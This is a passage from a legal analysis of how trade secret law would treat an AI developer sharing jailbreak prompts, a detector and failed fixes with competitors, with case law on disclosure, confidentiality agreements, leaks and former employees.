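A must also be able to tell a court exactly what its secret is. In *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc* (2025), a dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies, the Ninth Circuit required enough detail to separate the secret from general knowledge in the trade and from the special knowledge of skilled people. It reversed a trial judge who had struck out nine of Quintara's eleven claimed secrets before the parties exchanged evidence on them. Under federal law, courts usually decide whether the description is detailed enough at summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) or at trial, whereas California's statute requires the claimant to identify its secrets before it can demand evidence about them.

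The claimant must still describe its secrets precisely later. *No Do-Over* (Crouch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the Federal Circuit upheld a summary judgment against Applied Predictive Technologies, which had not adequately identified the boundaries of its secrets. *Readily Ascertainable* (WilmerHale, 2026) describes another 2026 case, in which the Seventh Circuit rejected claims to software secrets that the claimant had described by function rather than technical detail. A claim to "a program that recognises dangerous prompts" would probably fail for the same reason. Instead, A would have to describe which features the program examines, how it combines them and where it sets the threshold for blocking a request.

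Another problem is that the flaw is a family of prompts, so A would need a rule for deciding which prompts belong to it. A precise rule would also help people make new ones. Courts can restrict how the parties reveal secrets, but the defendant still has to learn enough to answer the claim. The Ninth Circuit recognised this difficulty in general terms, noting that a more precise claim reveals more to a rival about where the real secrets lie.

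Jones Day observes that companies often document failures less well than successes, which makes the failures harder to protect. So that it can easily describe each failed fix later, A should record what it changed, how it tested the change and why it gave up. It should also estimate the value of each fix separately. WilmerHale describes a Fifth Circuit decision against Trinseo, which had calculated damages for all its alleged secrets together. The jury found misappropriation of only four and had no reasonable basis for working out what those four were worth.

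### What an employee may take to a new job

An engineer who leaves A for B may take her general knowledge, skill and experience with her, but not A's trade secrets. Ferzacca describes how to distinguish the two as one of the most heavily litigated questions in trade secret law. The engineer may use her general understanding of how people attack models, even if she acquired it at A, but she clearly may not take the detector's code. Her memory that one particular fix failed could count as either general knowledge or a trade secret.

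Some courts can also restrain a former employee who would "inevitably" use the old employer's secrets in the new job, even if she never signed a noncompete agreement. Ferzacca considers this especially threatening when the secret is knowledge of what does not work, because people find it hard to avoid using such knowledge.

The rule creates an unusual problem in safety work. If the engineer watches B install a fix that she knows attackers can defeat, her silence protects A's investment in research but leaves B's users exposed. An agreement between A and B that covers failed fixes would let her warn B, provided it applies to what she remembers as well as what A formally sends.

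### Publishing part of a finding

A can publish a method and still keep trade secrets in the details needed to make it work well. Suppose its paper explains that the detector is a small model, trained on artificial examples of dangerous prompts, which checks each request before the main model answers. That general design is now public. A can still keep secret:

- the parameters, meaning the numerical values the detector learned in training and the settings A chose for it;
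- the data, including the training examples and the experts' grades;
- the tooling, the software that generates new examples and tests the detector against them.

Each of these must pass the value test again, measured against what a reader of the paper already knows. A has little left to protect if a competent team could find equally good settings in an afternoon, but it still has a real advantage if that team would need three months and thousands of expert judgments. A must also define the remaining secret without relying on the published design, so it cannot claim "our method of training a detector" and leave the court to separate the secret parts from the public ones.

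Several partial publications can together disclose more than A intended. Under the traditional approach Sprankling describes, a secret is not readily ascertainable merely because someone could in theory reconstruct it from scattered references. That approach assumes a human reader with limited time. Sprankling expects courts eventually to ask what an AI system could discover. A's competitors have some of the most capable systems for assembling a secret from a paper, a model report and a conference talk.

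## Does a finding stay secret once competitors know it?

A developer can tell other people about a safety finding and still have a trade secret. US courts treat secrecy as relative, so they ask whether the information remains hard to obtain for others who could profit from it. In possibly the first reported US trade secret case, from 1837, the owner of a Massachusetts chocolate mill agreed to sell his secret process along with the mill. *The Maryland Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (Babirak, 2002) notes that two or three other people in the company also knew the process but had sworn in writing not to reveal it. The court still ordered the seller not to disclose the secret to others.

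A federal appeals court applied the same idea in *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek Inc* (Gee, 1986). Metallurgical recovered tungsten carbide, a valuable industrial compound, from scrap metal, and had made four changes to a faulty furnace. It revealed the changes to a manufacturer it hoped would build a second furnace, and to a European licensee that paid royalties. Former staff of its original supplier later built a furnace with the same changes for another company, Smith International. When Metallurgical sued, Smith argued that Metallurgical had already given the secret away.

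Judge Gee disagreed because Metallurgical had told only two businesses, without any public announcement, and had done so expecting to profit. Metallurgical had not proved that either business owed it a duty of confidence, but he treated confidentiality as one factor to weigh, not a requirement. The court ordered a new trial, so it decided only that a jury could find a trade secret on these facts.

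A would have one advantage over Metallurgical, a written confidentiality agreement. But A gives its finding away, so it would have to point to a less direct benefit than a furnace or royalties, such as receiving other members' findings in return. A more serious difference is that A would be telling its competitors the secret, while Metallurgical's competitors still did not have it. Metallurgical's vice president testified that the process gave the company an advantage over its only two competitors.

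Under the flexible test in section 39 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition, information is secret enough if others who could exploit it would find it difficult or costly to acquire without wrongdoing. The Institute also supports allowing limited disclosure, on the ground that trade secret law should discourage owners from hoarding useful knowledge and help them pass it to people who can use it. That reasoning suits a safety exchange well, although the Institute had employees, agents and licensees in mind, not a group of rivals.

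### When A tells every leading competitor

The main threat to A's position comes from a comment on section 1 of the Uniform Act. The drafters wrote that information is not a trade secret if the "principal persons" who can obtain economic benefit from it are aware of it. The 1979 version referred to a single "principal person", and the text published by WIPO shows that the drafters changed this to the plural in 1985. A court can therefore no longer rely on the comment to deny protection merely because the company with the most to gain knows the secret. But if A tells the other five members of the Forum, it may well have told all the principal persons.

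The comment is not law. The Act's test is whether the information is "generally known" to other people who can obtain economic value from it, and the word "principal" appears in neither the Act nor the federal statute. But a court unsure what "generally known" means is likely to consult the drafters' comment, which can be read in two ways.

One reading takes the comment literally. The drafters referred to people who are "aware" of the information and made no exception for those who had promised to keep it secret. In a comment on court orders, they also described a three-firm industry in which one firm owns a secret, another misappropriates it, and the third later lawfully reverse engineers it. They concluded that no trade secret remains, because everyone who could profit from the information now knows it.

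This reading also makes economic sense. If all five competitors have the detector and may install it in their own models, it gives A no advantage over them. In an ordinary licence, the owner earns royalties from the companies that use its secret. The Forum's published terms allow members to use what they receive to improve their safeguards, and contain no mention of payment.

On the other reading, information is not "generally known" when everyone who knows it has a duty to protect it. Under the same comment, an owner may make "controlled disclosure to employees and licensees" without losing the secret. If competitors' knowledge alone ended protection, a company that licensed its process to all the main manufacturers in its industry would lose the secret, however strict the licences. The drafters' three-firm example doesn't contradict this reading, because the firm that reverse engineered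 the secret, unlike A's competitors, owed nobody a duty and could freely use, publish or sell it.

Protecting the secret also makes economic sense on this reading, because it still gives its holders an advantage over outsiders. These include smaller developers, foreign developers, companies that sell security software and large developers outside the Forum, such as xAI. An outsider without the detector must spend time and money building one, or offer a model that is easier to abuse.

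The second reading is better for most findings. It fits the drafters' approval of controlled disclosure and the statute's test, which is whether information is generally known, not how many companies know it. But A would still have to prove value. It could no longer point to an advantage over the other members, so it would need evidence about outsiders, such as an offer from a smaller developer to pay for the detector.

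The answer may differ between A's four items. Almost any company that runs a model could use the detector, so plenty of outsiders could still profit from it. A failed fix may be useful only to companies whose models have a particular design. If the Forum's members are the only companies with such models, no outsider could profit from knowing about the failure, and A would have little left to protect under either reading.

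A's position would be weaker still if the five companies had each found the flaw themselves. A company that did so owes A no duty to keep the flaw secret and can publish it at any time, although independent discovery does not in itself end protection. A also could not argue that promises of confidentiality had kept the flaw from being generally known. A might learn this only after sharing, when the others reply that they already knew.

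### Cases about industry-wide licensing

No reported decision appears to settle whether information remains a trade secret after its owner has shared it with every leading competitor under a duty of confidence. The closest cases concern licensing schemes.

One case involved the system that scrambles films on DVDs to prevent copying. Makers of players needed to know how the system worked, so the film and electronics industries set up an association to license it. Every licensee had to keep the technology confidential, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004). But a program that defeated the system appeared online in October 1999, and the association sued people who had posted it, including Bunner.

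The trial judge found that the system was a trade secret and that the association had made reasonable efforts to protect it for nearly three years. This finding helps A because the licensees included competing manufacturers. Much of the secret's value also lay in keeping it from people who would copy films, which resembles A's interest in keeping the prompts from attackers. However, the judge made the finding at an early stage of the case. The appeal court overturned the judge's order because of the leak, and did not have to decide whether a secret survives when a whole industry holds it under licence. Each licensee also received a different master key, so they did not all hold identical information.

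The other case concerned a way of coating sheet steel with aluminium and zinc. BIEC, which licensed the process, sued former executives who had started a rival technical service. *BIEC International, Inc. v. Global Steel Services, Ltd* (Van Antwerpen, 1992) records facts close to the consortium problem, because BIEC's licensees were the only producers of this type of steel in the world. If a court counted only existing producers, everyone who could profit from the technology would already have it.

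But BIEC's history shows why counting only existing producers would be too narrow. Its predecessor sought licensees among large steel companies that already coated steel with zinc, because they could easily adapt their equipment. Nearly all the companies that took licences between 1979 and 1986 had experience in zinc coating. They made nothing with the new process before they signed, but they plainly could have profited from it. Likewise, a small developer that has no detector today, or a security company planning to sell one, should count among those who could profit from A's secret.

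### The European test

The EU directive and TRIPS both define secrecy by what is known among people in the circles that normally deal with that kind of information. Their definition has no equivalent of the comment about "principal persons".

The European test could help A because the relevant circle may be larger. University researchers, independent testers and security consultants all deal with jailbreaks, whether or not they could profit from A's prompts. Six companies are a small part of that circle, so a court could more easily find that the prompts are not generally known within it.

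But the larger circle could also hurt A. Suppose academic researchers had been exchanging the prompts for months without any other developer noticing. A US court might still find a trade secret, since the companies that could profit do not know the prompts and perhaps could not easily find them. But a European court might find that people who normally deal with jailbreaks already know the prompts.

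The difference may be small in practice. Jorda, in a chapter on trade secret licensing, thinks the treaty definition follows the Uniform Act. WIPO's *Guide to Trade Secrets and Innovation* describes the relevant group as people in the "business sector", which is closer to the American test. A would also still have to prove commercial value by showing what it gains from outsiders not knowing the finding.

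### One recipient, six members and a leak

Suppose first that A gives all four items to B alone, under a confidentiality agreement. The trade secrets should survive, because the other four competitors and all the outsiders still lack the information. If B starts selling the detector to banks, it cannot defend itself by arguing that A's disclosure to B ended the secrecy. The exception would be a failed fix that could help only A and B, perhaps because no other company uses the same model design. B could then argue that the fix was no longer secret, because everyone who could profit from it already knew about it.

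Suppose A tells all five competitors, so that six members have the information. If B again sells the detector, the outcome of the dispute is much harder to predict. B would rely on the "principal persons" comment. A would answer that all six have a duty to keep the detector secret and that outsiders need it.

A hypothetical industry shows why both arguments are plausible. Twenty companies could use the detector, and the six members earn 90% of the industry's revenue. Fourteen of the 20 do not have the detector, so it is hardly "generally known" by number. But the six that have it earn most of the revenue, so they look like the principal persons. A court might also consider who would benefit most from the detector. A small developer with two safety engineers may have no practical alternative, while a large one can build its own. B's attempt to sell the detector would also be evidence for A,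 because companies would not pay for a product they already had.

In the third version, an engineer at B also gives the information to a newspaper. The effect depends on what the newspaper prints. A report that a serious flaw exists does not reveal the prompts, which could still be secret. If the newspaper puts the prompts online, they may soon be generally known. According to the California Court of Appeal, online publication does not necessarily destroy a trade secret if it is so obscure, brief or limited that the relevant people do not learn of it. They would probably learn of a newspaper story about a flaw in every leading model.

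A would have to act very quickly. Babirak describes a 1995 case in which a former member of the Church of Scientology posted church documents online. The church obtained a court order against him less than two weeks later, but a federal court in Virginia held that the documents were not trade secrets. They had been available to millions of internet users for more than ten days and had also been in an open court file. Church members had tried to stop people from reading that file by checking it out every day until closing time.

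The DVD association was slower. The program that defeated its system appeared in early October 1999, and by early November news sites were telling readers they could download it. Lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters demanding its removal, but only about 25 of the sites came down. When the association sued at the end of December, it had found the program, or links to it, on at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries.

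The trial judge in that case had ordered the defendants to remove the program. He worried that if publication ended protection, thieves would publish secrets as widely as possible to destroy them. That concern is reasonable, but the order could not make the program secret again. The appeal court held that Bunner was not liable if the information was already public when he posted it, because it was then no longer a secret. The association had no evidence of when he posted it. Even if he had done so before the information became public, an order against further disclosure was pointless once everyone could obtain the program elsewhere.

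An order of this kind also restricts speech. In an earlier ruling in the same dispute, *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that the order did not violate free speech rights, provided trade secret law justified it. The Court of Appeal therefore itself examined the evidence of secrecy instead of deferring to the trial judge. A would probably face similarly close scrutiny if it asked a court to stop a website or newspaper from publishing the finding, and the public interest in knowing about the flaw would be a further obstacle.

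### Who is liable after a leak

Even if the leak ends trade secret protection, A can still sue for earlier misappropriation. B's engineer disclosed the information while it was secret, and according to the American Law Institute, liability for such a disclosure continues after secrecy is lost. The newspaper might rely on the privilege for disclosures about public safety.

How much A can recover depends on how long the misappropriation gave someone an advantage. Under the Uniform Act, A can claim for the period when the information was still secret, and for any later period when the wrongdoer remained ahead of honest competitors. Suppose B wrongly began selling the detector in January, the design became public in March, and other companies needed until May to make competing products from it. A could claim for January to May, but not for B's later sales. A court can limit an order against B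 in the same way, since the order is meant only to remove B's head start.

The law is less certain for the other members. Suppose company D, which received the detector from A in confidence, waits until the leak and then sells it. The American Law Institute reports that courts disagree about such cases. Some have refused to consider that the information had become public, at least where the defendant had learned it from the owner. Others hold that the duty of confidence ends once the information is no longer secret. The Institute prefers the second approach where anyone could readily obtain the information from public sources, because requiring D to get another copy of what it already has would serve no purpose.

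Company C is not a Forum member, but B's engineer secretly sent it the detector before any public leak. C may have had reason to know that this disclosure was unauthorised. Courts consider whether a recipient knew of industry customs that would suggest as much, and C probably knows that Forum members share information in confidence. Deliberately asking no questions would not necessarily protect C.

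C may have installed the detector by the time A discovers the leak. If a court ordered C to remove it, C's users would be less safe. In exceptional circumstances, the Uniform Act allows courts to let the use continue in return for a reasonable royalty. The drafters cite a 1967 case in which a New York court refused to stop a misappropriator from supplying a weapons control system for military aircraft, because stopping the supply would have endangered American personnel in Vietnam. A judge could reason similarly about a detector that prevents people from obtaining help with biological weapons. A might therefore receive royalties but be unable to stop C from using the detector.

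### What is left if the trade secret is lost

If a court decides that sharing with five competitors ended the trade secret, A's best remaining claim is for breach of contract. The Uniform Act does not displace that claim, even if a court has to infer the contract from the parties' conduct. A would have to show that B promised to use the detector only for its own models and then sold it to banks, but would not have to identify the principal persons in the industry.

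The contract does depend partly on trade secret law, however. The American Law Institute says that whether a promise not to use information is reasonable depends mainly on whether the information qualifies as a trade secret. A court may refuse to enforce a promise that covers generally known information, because the promise would restrict competition for no good reason. Unless the parties clearly agree otherwise, courts usually treat a promise of confidentiality as ending when the information becomes generally known or readily available by proper means.

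B should not be able to use this rule against A by arguing that the detector became generally known once all the members received it. The members have the detector only because they promised to protect it, and an agreement would be useless if it expired once everyone had joined. A can remove most of the doubt by stating in the agreement that disclosure to other members does not end the duty. Information that leaks to the public is different, because B could then obtain it without relying on A. Even after publication, though, the American Law Institute accepts that B could remain bound by a promise to pay royalties, since the payments reflect the head start B received.

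In England, A could also sue for breach of confidence under *Coco v Clark*. That claim does not depend on independent economic value, so it should survive against B even though four other companies know the information in confidence. A might get an injunction, although the judge in *Coco* was inclined to award only money in commercial cases. In *Morison v. Moat*, an 1851 decision that Babirak discusses, an English court ordered a defendant to stop using the secret recipe for "Morison's Universal Medicine", which he had learned through a breach of contract and good faith. The judge noted that earlier courts had based their power to intervene on property, contract, or trust or confidence, and he thought he clearly had that power whichever basis was correct.

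A would find it harder to bring the same claim in a US state that has adopted the Uniform Act, because Section 7 displaces non-contractual claims that overlap with a trade secret claim. A could argue that Section 7 does not affect its claim, because the court has just decided that the information is not a trade secret, and the section expressly preserves civil remedies that are not based on trade secret misappropriation. B would reply that A was trying to use a different claim to obtain protection that the Act denies to such information.

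B has the stronger argument. The American Law Institute reports that some courts have allowed claims for disclosing confidential business information that was not a trade secret. But many of those courts used an older, narrower definition of a trade secret, and the information would probably qualify today. The Institute would require proof of a trade secret unless the duty of confidence protects some other interest, such as an employee's loyalty to an employer or a patient's trust in a doctor. Competing developers have no relationship of that kind.

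A therefore needs a contract with every company it tells, including those outside the Forum. Suppose A wants xAI to know about the flaw immediately and emails it the prompts, marked "confidential". Under the American Law Institute's rule, a recipient that had no chance to refuse the information before receiving it does not owe a duty of confidence. The prompts might remain secret if xAI chose not to pass them on, but A could not require xAI to keep them confidential. If xAI agreed to confidentiality before A sent the prompts, A would have a promise it could enforce.

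## What secrecy measures does the law expect?

A developer that shares a finding must also have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, but the US statutes do not list these measures. The Uniform Act's drafters, in the text published by WIPO, give three examples from decided cases: telling employees that a trade secret exists, showing it only to people who need it, and controlling who enters the plant. They add that courts do not demand extreme and unduly expensive precautions against industrial espionage.

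Judge Posner gave the best-known account of how much effort to protect a secret is enough in *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries*, a 1991 Seventh Circuit decision that WIPO reproduces. Rockwell made newspaper printing presses and paid outside machine shops to make some of the spare parts. The shops worked from drawings that showed materials, dimensions and methods of manufacture. Two Rockwell employees later joined DEV, a competitor. Before one of them left, a guard had caught him taking drawings out of the plant. When Rockwell sued, it found 100 of its drawings in DEV's possession, and DEV could not show that anyone had lawfully supplied them.

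Rockwell's precautions had obvious gaps. It kept the drawings in a vault, stamped them as proprietary, and required its 200 engineers and the machine shops to sign confidentiality agreements. But engineers and shops could make copies, and Rockwell let shops keep drawings after they finished a job or lost a bid for one. Tens of thousands of copies were in circulation. The trial judge ruled, without holding a trial, that Rockwell had no trade secrets.

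The appeal court reversed that ruling. Posner reasoned that each further precaution makes a leak less likely but also costs money and slows down the people who need the information. He wrote that "perfect security is not optimum security". If Rockwell had banned copying, its engineers would have had to share a single drawing, and the shops could hardly have made the parts. The test is whether the benefit of extra security would have outweighed the added expense and delay, and a judge can decide that without a trial only in an extreme case. A jury later found for Rockwell and awarded it $2.67 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rockwell Graphic Wins Injunction*.

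Suppose A could require its competitors to read the prompts only on isolated computers. This would cost $100,000 in lost time and reduce the chance of a leak from 5% to 2%. If a leak would cost A $10 million, the precaution saves an expected $300,000 and is worth taking. If a leak would cost A only $1 million, the expected saving is $30,000, and a court should not hold the omission against A. Posner accepted that nobody can calculate this precisely in a real case.

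His test is about protecting the owner's investment. If the prompts leaked, A might lose little money, but the leak could still help thousands of people misuse every leading model, so precautions that satisfy a court may be too weak for safety. Excessive precautions are also dangerous if they delay repairs.

Precautions are evidence of a secret's value, and they also help show whether a competitor obtained it improperly. If an owner guards a finding closely, a competitor that has it is less likely to have obtained it honestly. Posner's further reason for requiring precautions was that an owner that has let its secret become public should not collect damages from someone who could have taken it freely.

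### How holders lose under their own agreements

Rockwell had given nothing to the company it was suing. A holder that sues a recipient must also show that it followed their agreement. In the Federal Circuit's *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), Convolve had developed a way to make computer disk drives both fast and quiet, and presented it to Compaq and the drive manufacturer Seagate, hoping to license it. Its agreement with Seagate covered spoken information only if Convolve said at the time that it was confidential and confirmed this in writing within 20 days, describing what it had disclosed.

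The parties put confidentiality in writing for a meeting in October 1998. After two presentations in 1999, Convolve sent Seagate copies of slides from one and a letter about the other, but never stated in writing that the information was confidential. The court held that Seagate owed no duty of confidentiality for seven of the claimed secrets, and that any of the seven that had been secret stopped being so when Convolve disclosed them. A Seagate employee testified that he thought everything was confidential, but this did not help Convolve, because one person's private belief does not change a contract. The October paperwork further weakened Convolve's case, since it showed that both sides knew written confirmation was required.

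Convolve also argued that Seagate had an implied duty of confidence under California's trade secret statute, but the court replied that a written agreement on the same subject displaces any implied duty. Convolve might therefore have had a better argument with no agreement. Faegre Drinker's *Federal Court Addresses Trade-Secret Protection When Startups Pitch to Venture Capital Investors* (2026) describes a 2026 case in which Neuron Space showed investors images marked "Confidential & Proprietary" without asking them to sign anything. A California federal judge let Neuron Space's claim go to trial because experts disagreed about whether investors customarily keep such material secret.

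A confidentiality agreement can also be unenforceable if the owner of the information did too little else to protect it. In the Seventh Circuit case *nClosures Inc. v. Block & Co., Inc.* (2014), nClosures designed metal cases for tablets and gave its design files to Block, a manufacturer, under a confidentiality agreement. Within a year Block had developed a competing case. nClosures sued for breach of contract and lost, because under Illinois law courts enforce a confidentiality agreement only if the owner made reasonable efforts to keep the information confidential. nClosures had not marked the drawings as confidential or stored them on a computer with limited access. It also had no confidentiality agreements with its freelance designer or the manufacturers of earlier versions.

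A can therefore weaken its contract with one recipient by being careless with another, at least in Illinois. Suppose all five competitors sign confidentiality agreements, but A gives the same prompts to freelance testers who have signed nothing. B could argue that a court shouldn't enforce B's agreement because A gave the testers the prompts without one.

Technical security does not make up for a lack of promises of secrecy. In *Turret Labs v. CargoSprint* (2022), Turret Labs had let the airline Lufthansa decide who could use its air cargo software. It alleged that CargoSprint had posed as a legitimate user, studied the program and built a copy. Turret Labs kept its servers in monitored cages and required passwords. The Second Circuit called the secured servers "largely irrelevant" because Lufthansa could let people in, and Turret Labs had not alleged that Lufthansa or any user had promised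 secrecy. The court upheld the dismissal of the case, which had come before any evidence was considered.

The decisions in *Convolve* and *Turret Labs* are not binding precedents, but other courts also give great weight to promises of secrecy. McGuireWoods' *Passwords Aren't Enough* draws the same lesson from a 2025 case in New York. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*, the Fourth Circuit has accepted that confidentiality agreements with employees may be enough on their own, at least for a claim to survive its first stage. To avoid Turret Labs' mistake when sharing through an intermediary that can admit new recipients, A needs the intermediary to promise to admit only those who have agreed to secrecy.

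### When the duty expires

Many confidentiality agreements end after a few years, while a trade secret can last indefinitely. The Ninth Circuit's *BladeRoom Group Ltd. v. Emerson Electric Co* (2021) shows how expensive the mismatch can be. BladeRoom and Emerson, competitors in building data centres, signed a confidentiality agreement in August 2011 while discussing a sale of BladeRoom. The talks failed, Emerson won a contract from Facebook, and BladeRoom sued. A jury awarded BladeRoom $30 million, and the judge added $30 million in punitive damages.

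The appeal court set all of it aside and ordered a new trial. The agreement, which followed English law, ended Emerson's duties after two years, and the trial judge had wrongly stopped Emerson from telling the jury so. The jury had not said when Emerson misused the information, so nobody could tell whether the misuse happened before the duties expired.

US courts disagree about whether trade secret protection ends when a non-disclosure agreement expires. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that at least two have treated a time limit as a failure to take reasonable measures. Holland & Knight's *Trade Secrets and Non-Disclosure Agreements* describes two California decisions that let the jury weigh the expiry along with the other evidence. One was an earlier ruling in the BladeRoom dispute.

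A North Carolina judge took a similar view when a former United Therapeutics employee joined a competitor after his three-year duty had ended. She refused to dismiss the claim, calling a confidentiality agreement "only one tool among many" (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, *Contract*, 2024). The company could also point to its staff handbook and technology policy (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly, *Business Court moves trade secret dispute forward*, 2024).

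The more protective reading is plausible, since a company can guard a secret well without a perpetual contract. But that reading makes little practical difference, because a recipient whose duty has ended may be free to publish the secret. A's agreement should set a fixed period for ordinary confidential information and state that the duty continues for each trade secret until that secret becomes public through no fault of the recipient.

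### What a sharing agreement should contain

The agreement must be strict enough to bind a competitor. It must also be simple enough for engineers to follow in an emergency, because having a rule that nobody follows can be worse than having no rule, as it was for Convolve.

Marking is the easiest term to get right. A should label each file and confirm spoken disclosures in writing. The agreement should also avoid a deadline that ends protection if A misses it, as in Convolve. It could, for instance, protect anything a reasonable recipient would recognise as confidential, even if A forgets the label. Labelling too much is relatively safe. DEV argued that Rockwell had forfeited its rights by stamping drawings as confidential when they were not secret, and Posner replied that no such rule exists.

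Recipients should be named people, with a short procedure for adding others. According to the law firm Finnegan, a trade judge found one company's measures reasonable because it vetted its partners, had them sign before it shared anything, and shared only the minimum they needed. A could similarly give B's security team the prompts and the detector, but send the failed fixes only if B plans similar work.

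The agreement also needs a list of permitted uses, such as the Forum's nine. A duty of secrecy alone would not stop B from selling a product that contains the detector but doesn't reveal how it works.

Access logs serve the same purpose as signing drawings out of Rockwell's vault. If B keeps the files in one restricted folder and records who opens them, the log can show that a product manager downloaded the detector a month before B began selling it or, in B's defense, that nobody on the product team ever opened the files. A will want the right to audit these records, but an auditor from A would see much of B's business. Using an independent auditor who reports only breaches would solve most of that problem.

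B should need A's written consent before passing anything to a contractor or outside tester. In the Neuron Space case, the defendant gave a document to a third party without permission and argued that this was harmless because the third party had signed a confidentiality agreement. According to Faegre Drinker, the judge disagreed, saying that the agreement might reduce the damages but the disclosure was still misappropriation.

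Ownership of improvements is more contentious. Suppose B doubles the detector's speed. B will expect to own its new code, but the improved version still contains A's secret, so without an agreement each company could block the other from using it. If A insisted on owning every improvement, B would have little reason to make or disclose any. A better rule for a safety group is that each company owns what it adds and lets the other members use it for the same safety purposes. A could then use the faster detector on its own models, and B still could not sell it to banks.

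Finally, when a member leaves, its access to new findings should stop at once, its duties of secrecy should continue, and it should return or delete the findings it already has. The same rules should apply if an outside company buys a member. But a departing member should keep any fix already running in its products, because removing it would expose users to a known attack.

### Why deletion is difficult after training

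Confidentiality agreements usually require the recipient to return or destroy the information. Rockwell did not enforce this requirement against its machine shops, and the court still let its case go to trial. But Rockwell's information was in drawings, which a shop can physically return.

A recipient may be unable to return a finding after using it to train a model. If B trains a model on examples made from A's prompts, as the Frontier Model Forum allows, the training slightly changes very many of the model's parameters. B can delete the prompts and the examples, but what the model learned from them isn't stored in a separate part that B could also delete.

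B could go back to a copy of the model saved before the training and repeat all its later work without A's material. That could be extremely expensive, and the new model would be vulnerable to the prompts again. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that try to remove the effect of particular training data without starting over. It is hard to verify that these methods have worked, because a model that no longer shows a piece of knowledge may still retain it. If B has used the first model to produce training data for its successor, the successor has the same problem.

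The agreement should therefore treat files and models differently. B would delete the prompts, the examples and any test sets it built from them, but keep a permanent right to use models it had already trained for permitted purposes. It would record which models those are. If B plans to publish a model's parameters, it should first check whether outsiders could recover A's prompts from them.

Where possible, B could put the finding in a separate filter that checks requests before they reach the main model. The filter may protect users less thoroughly than training does, but B can switch it off and delete it.

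### What staff remember

A residuals clause lets the recipient of confidential information use whatever its staff remember of it. The clause typically covers information held in "unaided memory", and often excludes anything memorised on purpose. It usually does not license patents or copyright. Large technology companies like these clauses because their engineers see many other companies' secrets and cannot sort their memories by source. Without one, B might worry that any engineer who reads A's file will expose B to a lawsuit over the engineer's next project.

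Many safety findings are easy to remember. No one could memorise the detector's parameters, but an engineer could remember the idea behind the prompts after reading them once, and the three failed fixes might take three sentences to describe. A broad residuals clause would let B use that idea and the failed fixes to plan its commercial research, even though the list of permitted uses forbids it. Trade secret law does not generally excuse someone for carrying a secret away in memory, but here A would have consented to the use by agreeing to the clause.

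The clause may also weaken A's claims against outsiders. If it lets B's staff not only use what they remember but also disclose it to anyone, a court might conclude that A did not take reasonable measures to keep the finding secret.

A should refuse a residuals clause or limit it to general skills and knowledge. If B insists on more, the clause should exclude the items A lists and give no right to disclose anything. It should also apply only to human memory, because B might otherwise argue that a model trained on A's prompts "remembers" them.

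### Staff who change employers and teams that stay apart

Staff movement creates a similar problem. Engineers who receive A's finding at B may later work for C, and A has no direct contract with them. B should have each recipient sign a promise to keep the finding confidential even after leaving, and should tell A when one of them joins another developer. A cannot expect B to stop the move, since California, where several leading developers are based, generally does not enforce noncompete agreements.

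Orrick's *Protecting Trade Secrets* (2025) advises AI companies to cut off a departing employee's access quickly, recover or delete confidential material, and consider a forensic search if the employee is joining a competitor. It also warns that job interviews can leak secrets. Many companies ask candidates to present past work, and a safety researcher could easily describe a jailbreak shared in confidence or a fix that failed. Orrick recommends live technical exercises instead. These also protect the new employer, because hiring someone who has just revealed a secret strengthens the former employer's claim.

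Within B, a separate team can receive A's information and keep it from staff who work on competing products. This makes misuse less likely, and if B's product engineers independently build a similar detector, B can defend itself by showing that they never saw A's. The same arrangement can keep news about a competitor's unreleased model from people who set prices and launch dates. A 2026 antitrust bill would also require internal controls.

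However, complete separation would defeat the purpose, because somebody has to repair the model. B's receiving team could turn the prompts into a test and tell the model engineers only whether each new version passes. That may be enough for a simple flaw, but to fix a harder one, the engineers will need to see the prompts and know why they work. B should therefore give access to a few named engineers and keep them off competing detector projects for a time. The failed fixes are the most awkward item, because if the receiving team tells the product team not to bother with an experiment, it has passed on most of the value of A's file, even if it gives no reason.

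### The same warning sent in two ways

Suppose all six companies have signed an agreement that, like Convolve's, requires written confirmation of informal disclosures within 20 days. A researcher at A posts the prompts in a chat group with 90 members, some of them freelance testers. The message reads "this breaks everyone's filters" and includes a link to the detector's code and a few lines about the three failed fixes, but no confidentiality label. An engineer at B copies everything to a channel that 700 colleagues can read, and six months later B starts selling the detector to banks.

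B can argue that it owed no duty because A never sent the confirmation. If Illinois law applies, B can also argue that A's carelessness makes the agreement unenforceable. The Seventh Circuit has refused to enforce an agreement over an unmarked memo that went to between 600 and 700 people, only some of whom had signed. A could answer that safety researchers all understand such messages to be confidential, but under the reasoning in *Convolve* the written agreement would probably override that custom. A could have avoided the first defence by sending the confirmation within 20 days, although it still could not have bound the freelance testers after the fact.

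In the documented version, A's researcher phones the security lead at each competitor that same evening and says the call is confidential. Within an hour, A uploads a labelled file to a restricted folder, open to three named people at each company. A cover note identifies the prompts and the detector, limits their use to protecting the recipient's own models, and confirms the call. A withholds the failed fixes until someone asks for them.

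The second warning takes perhaps an hour longer, and the competitors can begin repairs during the call. If B later sells the detector, A can produce the note, the agreement and a log of who downloaded the code. B would then find it very hard to argue that A had been careless, though it could still argue that a finding known to all six members is no longer secret.

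## What may others work out for themselves?

A has no trade secret claim against a competitor that honestly makes the same discovery, however carefully A guards its finding. US law accepts independent discovery and reverse engineering as proper, and the United States Code adds "any other lawful means of acquisition". Article 3 of the EU directive also treats independent discovery as lawful. It lets people observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, although those relying on lawful possession may have a valid duty not to.

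### Why the law allows it

The US Supreme Court gave its main reason in *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974). A division of Kewanee Oil had spent more than $1 million learning to grow large crystals for detecting radiation. Some of its employees left for Bicron, which grew a crystal of the same size within nine months. When Kewanee sued, Bicron argued that federal patent law barred Ohio from protecting trade secrets.

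The Court disagreed, partly because trade secret protection is much weaker than patent protection. If trade secrets blocked independent inventors, as patents do, a company could exclude them indefinitely without publishing anything. Because competitors are free to discover a secret for themselves, inventors still have good reason to apply for patents.

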